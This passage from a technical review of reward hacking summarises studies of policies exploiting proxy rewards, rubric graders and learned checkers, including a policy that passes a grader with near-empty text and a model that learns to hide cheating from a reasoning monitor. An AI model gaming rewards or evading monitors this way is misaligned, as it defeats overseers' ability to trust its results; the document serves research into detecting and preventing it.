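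The second reward may also miss a real improvement. If a checker already passes 98 percent of answers, its pass rate can barely rise, and the capture index will approach 1 however much the answers improve. A learned reward may undervalue a good strategy that its training data didn't include. New human judgements of that strategy can show whether the reward undervalues it, as in the previous section.

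Some gaps exist before training starts. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models gave about 0.1 standard deviations more unearned reward to policies built from the same family of language models. This advantage didn't grow with optimisation. The engineer should therefore subtract the initial gap before looking for a trend.

Logs can also be falsely reassuring. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained language models against other models acting as judges, and accuracy on the training samples rose early in some runs. The researchers checked four of those runs and found that the policy was mostly choosing its most likely answers more often. When they always took the most likely answer, accuracy did not detectably improve across all the judge-trained runs. Logging the accuracy of the most likely answer therefore removes the effect.

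### Sudden shifts in behaviour

In 2022, few researchers had systematically studied how reward hacking develops as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty hand-written rewards for four simulated environments. Each environment had a known function as its intended reward.

| Environment | Fault in the hand-written reward | Did the intended reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
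|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
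| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural networks, whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge an automated car onto the highway by slightly slowing the other cars. Networks above a certain size blocked the ramp, as in the first section's example. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commute time rose too. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but did political damage that the formula ignored.

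Pan and colleagues also tried other ways of making agents more capable. Finer control of acceleration left the traffic proxy about the same but lowered the intended reward. More testing for infection had a similar, smaller effect in the pandemic simulator. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the intended reward and then lowered it.

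These results show that correlation alone can miss reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and intended rewards over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. It was lower at the later checkpoint but still high, even where hacking occurred. Only the proxy that used speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation. Correlation can stay high while the average intended reward falls because it compares a policy's episodes with one another.

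Pan and colleagues then tested whether anomaly detectors could find the bad policies without seeing the intended reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. One used the average difference over an episode, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and another used the range of the differences, measured by Hellinger distance. The percentages give the chance that a detector rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

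| Task | Bad policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured too narrowly | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked on every task, and an engineer without labels wouldn't know which to trust. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies caught. On the first task the best F1 score was 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. Unusual actions can also be improvements, but a second reward at least gives an estimate of whether the change is good or bad.

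### Over-optimisation curves

In the over-optimisation experiment by Gao and colleagues, also from 2022, the large model that stood in for the intended reward had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels and kept the rest for testing. The first section gave their curve for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

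$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the score peaks at a $d$ of about 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55.

They proposed the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute $\alpha$ partly to the kind of noise selection shown in the best-of-n table, and $\beta$, the term that eventually turns the curve down, mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

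An engineer can't tell from the training reward when the large model's score peaks. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, which kept rising after the large model's score had started to fall. No single KL divergence is safe for every method either, since reinforcement learning reached the same point at a far higher KL than best-of-n sampling did. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the large model's score as stopping early.

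*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. More recent experiments differ on how far quality falls after its peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy whose rating under its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating under a common reference fell from 803 to 502. Wang, Du and colleagues mostly saw a plateau, which they credit to their KL penalty, and quality dropped more when they loosened it.

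### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues from the first section, hacking means that a proxy correlates with the intended reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising it produces a policy worse than the reference policy. If $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $R$ the intended reward and $\pi_0$ the reference policy, the condition on the correlation is

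$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde J_0}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J_0}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

where $\tilde J_0$ and $J_0$ are the two average rewards under the reference policy and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations.

This condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the intended reward with its sign reversed. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in three of Pan and colleagues' environments and on a language model. For the language model, they used a larger reward model as the intended reward. The proxy correlated with the intended reward under every reference policy, and optimising the proxy was harmful every time.

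| Setting | Intended reward, reference policy | Intended reward after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |

An engineer with two proxies can use the second reward in place of $R$ and raise an alarm when the trained policy's average on it falls below the reference policy's. This alarm may come late, because a policy that gains a lot and then loses most of the gain isn't hacking by this definition as long as it still beats the reference policy. Most of the runs by Wang, Du and colleagues would not raise the alarm, although up to two thirds of their proxy gain was error.

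Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gain in intended reward. If the proxy has risen by $G$ standard deviations, the intended reward has risen by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

of its own standard deviations. Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's states and actions have moved from the reference policy's. With $r = 0.8$ and $G = 1$, the guaranteed gain is 0.5 when $\chi^2$ is 1, but when $\chi^2$ is 4 the limit is negative and guarantees nothing. The engineer would have to estimate $r$ from human judgements of the reference policy's behaviour, since the correlation with another proxy could be high because of shared errors.

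### Rubric-based training

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model called the grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies took no part in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92 percent of both.

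To separate improvement from exploitation, the researchers looked only at criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $N$ be 1 for a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit, and let $w$ be the criterion's weight. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of those credits, the rate is 40 percent. This is a cautious estimate, because a single panel member's approval keeps a credit from counting as rejected.

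| Grader and subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rates were well above zero from the start because new credits include the grader's ordinary mistakes. The increase under the weak grader is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit it. The grader often gave full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

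The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint. The weak grader's reward kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern on harder HealthBench questions, where quality peaked near step 240 while the training score kept rising to 72 percent.

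Consulting three strong judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and calculated how much less likely the policy was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In the four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the measure peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. Each setting had only one run, so a different random seed could change the stopping points.

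The panel graded by the same criteria, so it could miss faults in the rubric. When it used the rubric to compare the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong grader, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90 percent of the weight rewarded including something, and only 9 percent rewarded correctness or leaving something out. A second reward that uses the same rubric will not reveal this kind of failure.

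### When the second reward becomes part of training

The selection argument assumes that training ignores the second reward's errors. Suppose the program in the best-of-n example instead picks the answer with the highest average of the two scores. The winner out of 100 now has a true quality of 2.05, up from 1.77 when the program selects on the hand-written score alone. But its hand-written and learned scores both average 3.07, so each overestimates its quality by 1.02 and the average gap between them is zero. Selecting on both rewards improves the result, but the average gap no longer reveals the remaining error.

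Using the second reward to choose a checkpoint produces a milder version of this effect. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 3.7 points better than it is. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes the part of the error that came from the original questions, but not any error that comes from a fault in the reward.

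A large, accurate reward model can be exploited too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit the reward model that served as their intended reward, so they did not train a language model on it. Pan and colleagues warn that an anomaly detector used in training would have to withstand the same optimisation. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

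Wang, Du and colleagues found early signs of a similar response when the alarm was set on the gap itself. During training, they audited any answer that one reward model scored more than a fixed amount above another, and reduced its reward if the larger models disagreed with the high score. Slightly more answers than expected then had gaps just below the threshold. Random audits were equally effective per audit and gave the policy no threshold to learn.

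## Rule-based checkers and learned graders for language models

Training runs for mathematics and code often start with a rule-based checker, and some add a learned grader to catch correct answers that the rules miss. The policy's reward then depends on both, so the engineer has to know which one is wrong when they disagree.

### From an answer to a reward

In a typical training run on mathematics, the policy writes several solutions to each question. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from each solution, puts it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. A learned grader is a language model that reads the final answer and the reference answer, sometimes along with the question, and decides whether the two answers match. With either method, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

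A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two that pass get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

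A checker gives a false positive when it rewards a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Suppose four of the eight answers were correct and the checker rejected two of them. Those two get −0.58, so training discourages them as much as the wrong answers. If instead one of the two accepted answers were wrong, training would encourage it as strongly as a correct one.

Two measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

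### What the rules miss in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used mathematics checkers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training data sets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the reference. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

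When the checkers accepted an answer, it was almost always correct, with precision over 99 percent in nearly every test. Recall was lower. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, averaged 86 percent recall on answers from a strong reasoning model, so it rejected about one correct answer in seven. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92 and 93 percent. Typical misses were an angle of 45° where the reference was π/4, and a written-out fraction where the reference was an equivalent binomial coefficient.

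Recall fell as the models improved, because strong models can solve complex questions whose correct answers the rules often reject. Recall also varied by subject, and on a set of general science questions the three checkers recognised only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. A checker's pass rate can therefore understate a policy's progress, and the checker can disagree with a grader more often even if the grader is working well.

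### A hybrid checker

Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid, which keeps every answer the rules accept and asks a learned grader about the ones they reject. A correct answer goes unrewarded only if both miss it. If the rules miss a share $m$ of correct answers and the grader misses a share $g$ of those, the hybrid's recall is

$$1 - mg$$

On the DeepscaleR data set, the rules missed 6.5 percent of correct answers, and a small general-purpose language model used as the grader missed half of those. The formula gives a recall of 96.75 percent for the hybrid, close to the measured 96.8 percent. The hybrid's precision was 98.6 percent, down from 99.5 percent for the rules alone, because it adds the grader's false positives to those of the rules.

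They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepscaleR and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone and 57.3 after training with the hybrid. The hybrid took 25.7 percent more training time, but training longer with the rules alone did not match its score.

### A more accurate grader that failed

The researchers next tried to improve the small grader by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own written judgements, keeping only those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, the grader's average precision rose from 68 to 73 percent and its recall from 49 to 62 percent.

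This more accurate grader did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the policy's reward suddenly rose while its score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had started submitting near-empty or meaningless text that the grader accepted. The same thing happened on two other data sets. The table compares these runs with runs that used General-Verifier, another group's grader, in the same hybrid design.

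| Training data and test | Rules alone | Hybrid with General-Verifier | Hybrid with the exploited grader | Exploitation visible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 450 steps |
| Skywork-OR1, same benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 400 steps |
| WebInstruct-Verified, graduate-level science | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 200 steps |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate how bad the exploited policies eventually became. Even so, the best score on the science test was below the 36.4 the policy scored before training. General-Verifier was also fine-tuned for grading, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure.

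Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative grader, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. They think generative graders are easier to mislead because a deceptive answer can influence the reasoning before the verdict. They tested this on 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. One generative grader accepted 77.9 percent of one kind, whereas xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most 1.1 percent of any kind in the main results.

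The small general-purpose grader that raised the benchmark average to 57.3 did badly on this test too, accepting more than 20 percent of several kinds of deceptive answer. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find these flaws. If a policy doesn't exploit a grader during training, that is therefore only limited evidence that a stronger policy won't. Larger graders were generally harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter grader specialised for mathematics still accepted 12 percent of deceptive answers on average.

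### One disagreement with two meanings

In a hybrid, the logs contain only disagreements in which the rules reject an answer and the grader accepts it. Early in training, this usually suggests that the rules failed to recognize a correct answer, but later it may mean that the policy is exploiting the grader.

Suppose the rules reject 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct. A grader with 50 percent recall and 70 percent precision on these answers accepts 50 correct ones and about 21 wrong ones. The rules are wrong in 70 percent of these disagreements. Later the policy also produces 200 worthless answers that the rules reject and the grader accepts. There are now about 271 disagreements, and the rules are wrong in only 18 percent of them, although the rules have not changed and the grader is as accurate as before on ordinary answers.

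An engineer who relied on the grader's original precision would blame the wrong reward, as in the earlier calculation with changing error rates. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an outside judge to tell the two cases apart. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the current policy answer them, and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's judgments.

| Rules | Grader | Outside judge | Likely explanation |
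|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Accepts | Accepts | The rules don't recognise a correct answer |
| Reject | Accepts | Rejects | The grader is wrong, and the policy may be exploiting it if such cases are increasing |
| Accept | Not asked | Rejects | The rules have a false positive that the hybrid can't detect |

GPT-4o was useful as an outside judge because the policy was not training on its verdicts. But it was not fully independent of the exploited grader, since its labels had determined which examples were used to fine-tune that grader. People had checked GPT-4o's verdicts on ordinary answers, which is a weaker test than checking them on the strange answers a policy gives late in training. An engineer should have people read some of those late answers as well.

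The hybrid cannot detect the cases in the last row of the table. This does little harm in mathematics, where the rules produce very few false positives, but it would do much more harm with a checker that accepts answers too easily.

### Which way each checker errs

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who wrote it.

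| Checker or grader | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that match a final answer | Rejects correct answers | In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct |
| Unit tests for programs | Accepts wrong programs | A search found a wrong repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of sampled software tasks |
| Unit tests written by a language model | Rejects correct programs | 61.9% of one set of tests were defective and rejected the reference solution |
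| Rules that test only part of the goal | Accepts wrong answers | One model listed answers without finding the underlying rule on up to 74% of hard logic tasks |
| General language models as graders | Accepts wrong answers | One accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones |

One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Even a program that checks formal proofs can reward the wrong thing, because it verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement correctly translates the original problem.

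Some disagreements between a checker and a learned grader come from the checker's settings. One audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of common checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Before concluding that either reward is wrong, an engineer can rescore the disputed answers under a second configuration, which takes very little compute.

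A stricter checker can also be wrong. For one set of Python problems, extended tests rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were incorrect.

### The signal factor

Suppose a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers it rejects, a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is the signal factor, also known as Youden's index:

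$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting the group's average reward removes any reward that correct and wrong answers share, leaving $J$ to distinguish them. On one mathematics benchmark in the survey, a rule-based checker had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent, so its signal factor was about 0.90. The language-model grader in the last row of the table had a signal factor of $1 - 0.336 - 0.162$, or about 0.50. Adding a grader to a set of rules raises the signal factor if the grader lowers the false-negative rate by more than it raises the false-positive rate.

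Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how training depends on $J$. In their model, if $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out and grading errors mainly slow learning. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over, and at zero, training has no overall direction. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors found the predicted boundary at zero.

Some policies tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, which gives a signal factor of 0.2. The policy still reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 percent without the errors. But another model collapsed when the researchers flipped only 30 percent, despite its higher signal factor. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false positives did more damage than false negatives.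 At a signal factor of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but the result means that a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that a checker is sound. Comparing two checkers on the same starting model, as the hybrid experiment did, is more informative.

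### Exploitable errors and frequent errors

The signal factor assumes that the policy can't influence the error rates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the case where it can. They trained two models on arithmetic problems with an exact checker, then added different faults to the checker.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives did too, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever caused them. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and went on to improve at arithmetic.

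Systematic false positives were more dangerous. In two of the experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent with one word and fell to 0.6 percent with another, compared with 85.6 percent under the exact checker. The results differed because answers with the first word still contained mostly correct arithmetic, whereas the second word led the policy to write program code and invent its output.

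Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*. Let $S_t$ be the answers that contain a pattern $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage of answer $y$ when an exact checker gives the rewards. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

If half of the answers in each group are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has −1. A pattern whose answers are correct three times in four has a conditional advantage of 0.5, and one whose answers are correct once in four has −0.5. When the checker rewarded patterns that were common at the start of training, those with a positive conditional advantage tended to stall it and those with a negative one tended to make it collapse. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually faded away.

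A checker's initial error rate could be misleading. When one faulty checker accepted any number within a certain range on either side of the correct one, accuracy levelled off. The researchers then removed one side of the range, so the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This reduced false positives at the start, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them consistently in that direction.

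An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that a positive signal factor at the start of reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the model will learn to answer correctly. A language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each question also included a hint that would pass the checker but was otherwise wrong. The model first learned from a mixture of answers, of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were wrong but accepted by the checker, and 40 percent were wrong and rejected. The checker accepts 30 of every 70 wrong answers in that mixture, so its signal factor is about 0.57. After reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The signal factor had fallen to almost zero because nearly all wrong answers now passed.

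Flaws in real checkers are not always this easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests whose gaps arose naturally. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20, and the false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated in tasks that an audit of the tests could identify before training, so the average error rate did not show where the problem was.

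An engineer can apply the same reasoning to the disagreements between a checker and a grader by sorting them into kinds, such as answers in an unusual format or with no working. The average advantage within each kind, as judged by an outside judge, estimates the conditional advantage. A common kind with a clearly negative average needs attention first, even if it accounts for few of the disagreements so far.

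### Errors that checkers and graders share

Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. If $k$ graders have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which gives $9/4.13$, or 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once.

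Rule-based checkers have a similar problem within a single question. If the rules can't interpret the reference answer, they may reject every correct answer to that question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured the correlation between a checker's errors on answers to the same question, and found 0.53 for answers from a small model and 0.66 for answers from a larger one. At 0.53, a group of eight answers contains as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the questions.

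Engineers should allow for this when they audit disagreements. At the same correlation, 400 disputed answers from 50 questions provide about as much information as 85 independent ones, so a confidence interval that treats all 400 as independent will be much too narrow. Drawing one disputed answer from each of many questions is better. Engineers should also break the results down by type of answer, since the same study found that no single checker was the most accurate in every category.

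### Comparing a flawed checker with a strict one before training

Some faults can be found before a policy exists to exploit them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately flawed checkers for arithmetic, tool calls (structured commands to other software) and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. A program then generated altered answers whose correctness was known in advance, and both versions of each checker scored them.

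| Task | Wrong answers per run | Flawed checker accepted | Strict checker accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

The cases to inspect are the ones the flawed checker accepts but the strict one rejects. Ray also added the stricter rules one at a time to see which mattered. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83 to 23 percent. A rule against contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors.

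Existing software had a milder version of the same problem. A widely used mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number but did not properly mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on the policy's instructions. A second checker accepted none of the 60 but could parse only 76 percent of the test answers, compared with 90 percent for the first. A third program, for tool calls, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it could not parse any of the 80 it was given. A false-positive rate of zero therefore means little unless the engineer also knows how many answers the checker could parse.

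To see whether optimisation would find the flaws, Ray ran a simple search that kept and modified high-scoring answers. With the flawed arithmetic checker as the reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15 percent of the answers. With the strict checker as the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and the checker accepted 76 percent of the answers. The test was small, used planted faults and a fixed set of answer templates, and did not involve training a language model. It shows that even a small comparison can find such faults, but not how often real policies would exploit them.

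### Predicting damage with an exact oracle

Arunkumar and colleagues' study of access rules, discussed in the first section, also tested other flawed checkers. Each request has ten features with a limited number of values, giving 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the exact reward. For each request, the program lists every smallest set of features that settles the decision. An explanation scores well if it cites such a set and little else.

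The researchers weakened the checker in seven ways. Before any training, they tested each version on pairs of explanations whose quality they controlled. The *selection error* is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half an error. If there are no ties, a selection error of $s$ corresponds to a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of $1-2s$.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each checker. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two random seeds.

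| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Looks only at the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Tests only whether the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features but ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
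| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an access policy with one rule missing | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |

The checker that looked only at the decision failed because the model almost always gave the right decision. Nearly every explanation therefore earned full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The model padded its explanations to exploit the two checkers that ignored extra features. Random misreading weakened training without encouraging any particular mistake.

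By the end of training, the checker with the missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the model trained with it did about as well as with the exact checker. The scores were still mostly in the right order, making this the language-model version of a reward difference that doesn't change behaviour. An engineer who looked only at the average gap would have rejected a usable checker. A language model used as a grader had a selection error of 0.090 and was slightly too harsh on average, and training with it led to a true score of 0.865.

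Checkers that overrated explanations did more damage than those that underrated them. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss in true score, compared with training on the exact checker, as

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error on the training tasks and $u$ is the share of training steps that provide a signal. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that were too generous and 0.77 for those that were too harsh. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half of the steps, the expected loss is about 0.18 for a generous checker and 0.08 for a harsh one.

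These coefficients should not be used elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, $\beta$ was only 0.57 for generous checkers and 0.18 for harsh ones. The checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, and none worked. The direction of the error and the ranking of the checkers replicated much better than the size of the damage.

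### Wrong answers that pass on many questions

Two checkers with the same error rate can also have different effects if their errors are spread differently across questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using 64 multiplication problems and a very small language model. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

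In theory this shouldn't matter. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model and reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ now the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer to a question gets the same boost, so the ratio of wrong to correct answers among them stays the same.

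Real training changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give that answer on others. Its probability falls when the model gives it on a problem where it is rejected. In the simplest version of the theory, the answer spreads when the share of problems on which it passes is larger than the share of all answers that currently pass.

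Before training, 12.8 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5 percent were wrong when each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0 percent when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4 percent and 84.0 percent, respectively. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference, which confirms that the shared parameters were responsible.

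For the fully shared answer, the final rate of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten random seeds, and in half of the runs it was below the original 12.8 percent. With larger training steps, the shared answer spread in every run.

Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of fault. One repair removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem. The other removed an equal number of errors, each specific to a single problem. The two repairs would score the same in an audit that counts errors. After training, true accuracy was 98.7 percent with the first repair and 90.9 percent with the second. With larger training steps, the difference was 38 percentage points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not show that one repair was worse.

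When reviewing answers that the grader accepts and an outside judge rejects, an engineer should therefore count how many different questions each kind of mistake appears on and how often the policy makes it. Li and colleagues suggest that the naturally leaky unit tests may have done little harm because their gaps differ from task to task, whereas a flaw that works on every task can spread quickly. Nobody has yet measured this effect in a full-sized language model.

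## Acting on a disagreement

Once an engineer knows which reward is wrong, they can repair it. Correcting a formula can be as simple as deleting the reward of 3 for entering B in the three-state world. The edit needs no new data, and people can still read the formula afterward. But someone has to know what to change, and designers who work by trial and error tend to stop as soon as the behaviour looks right.

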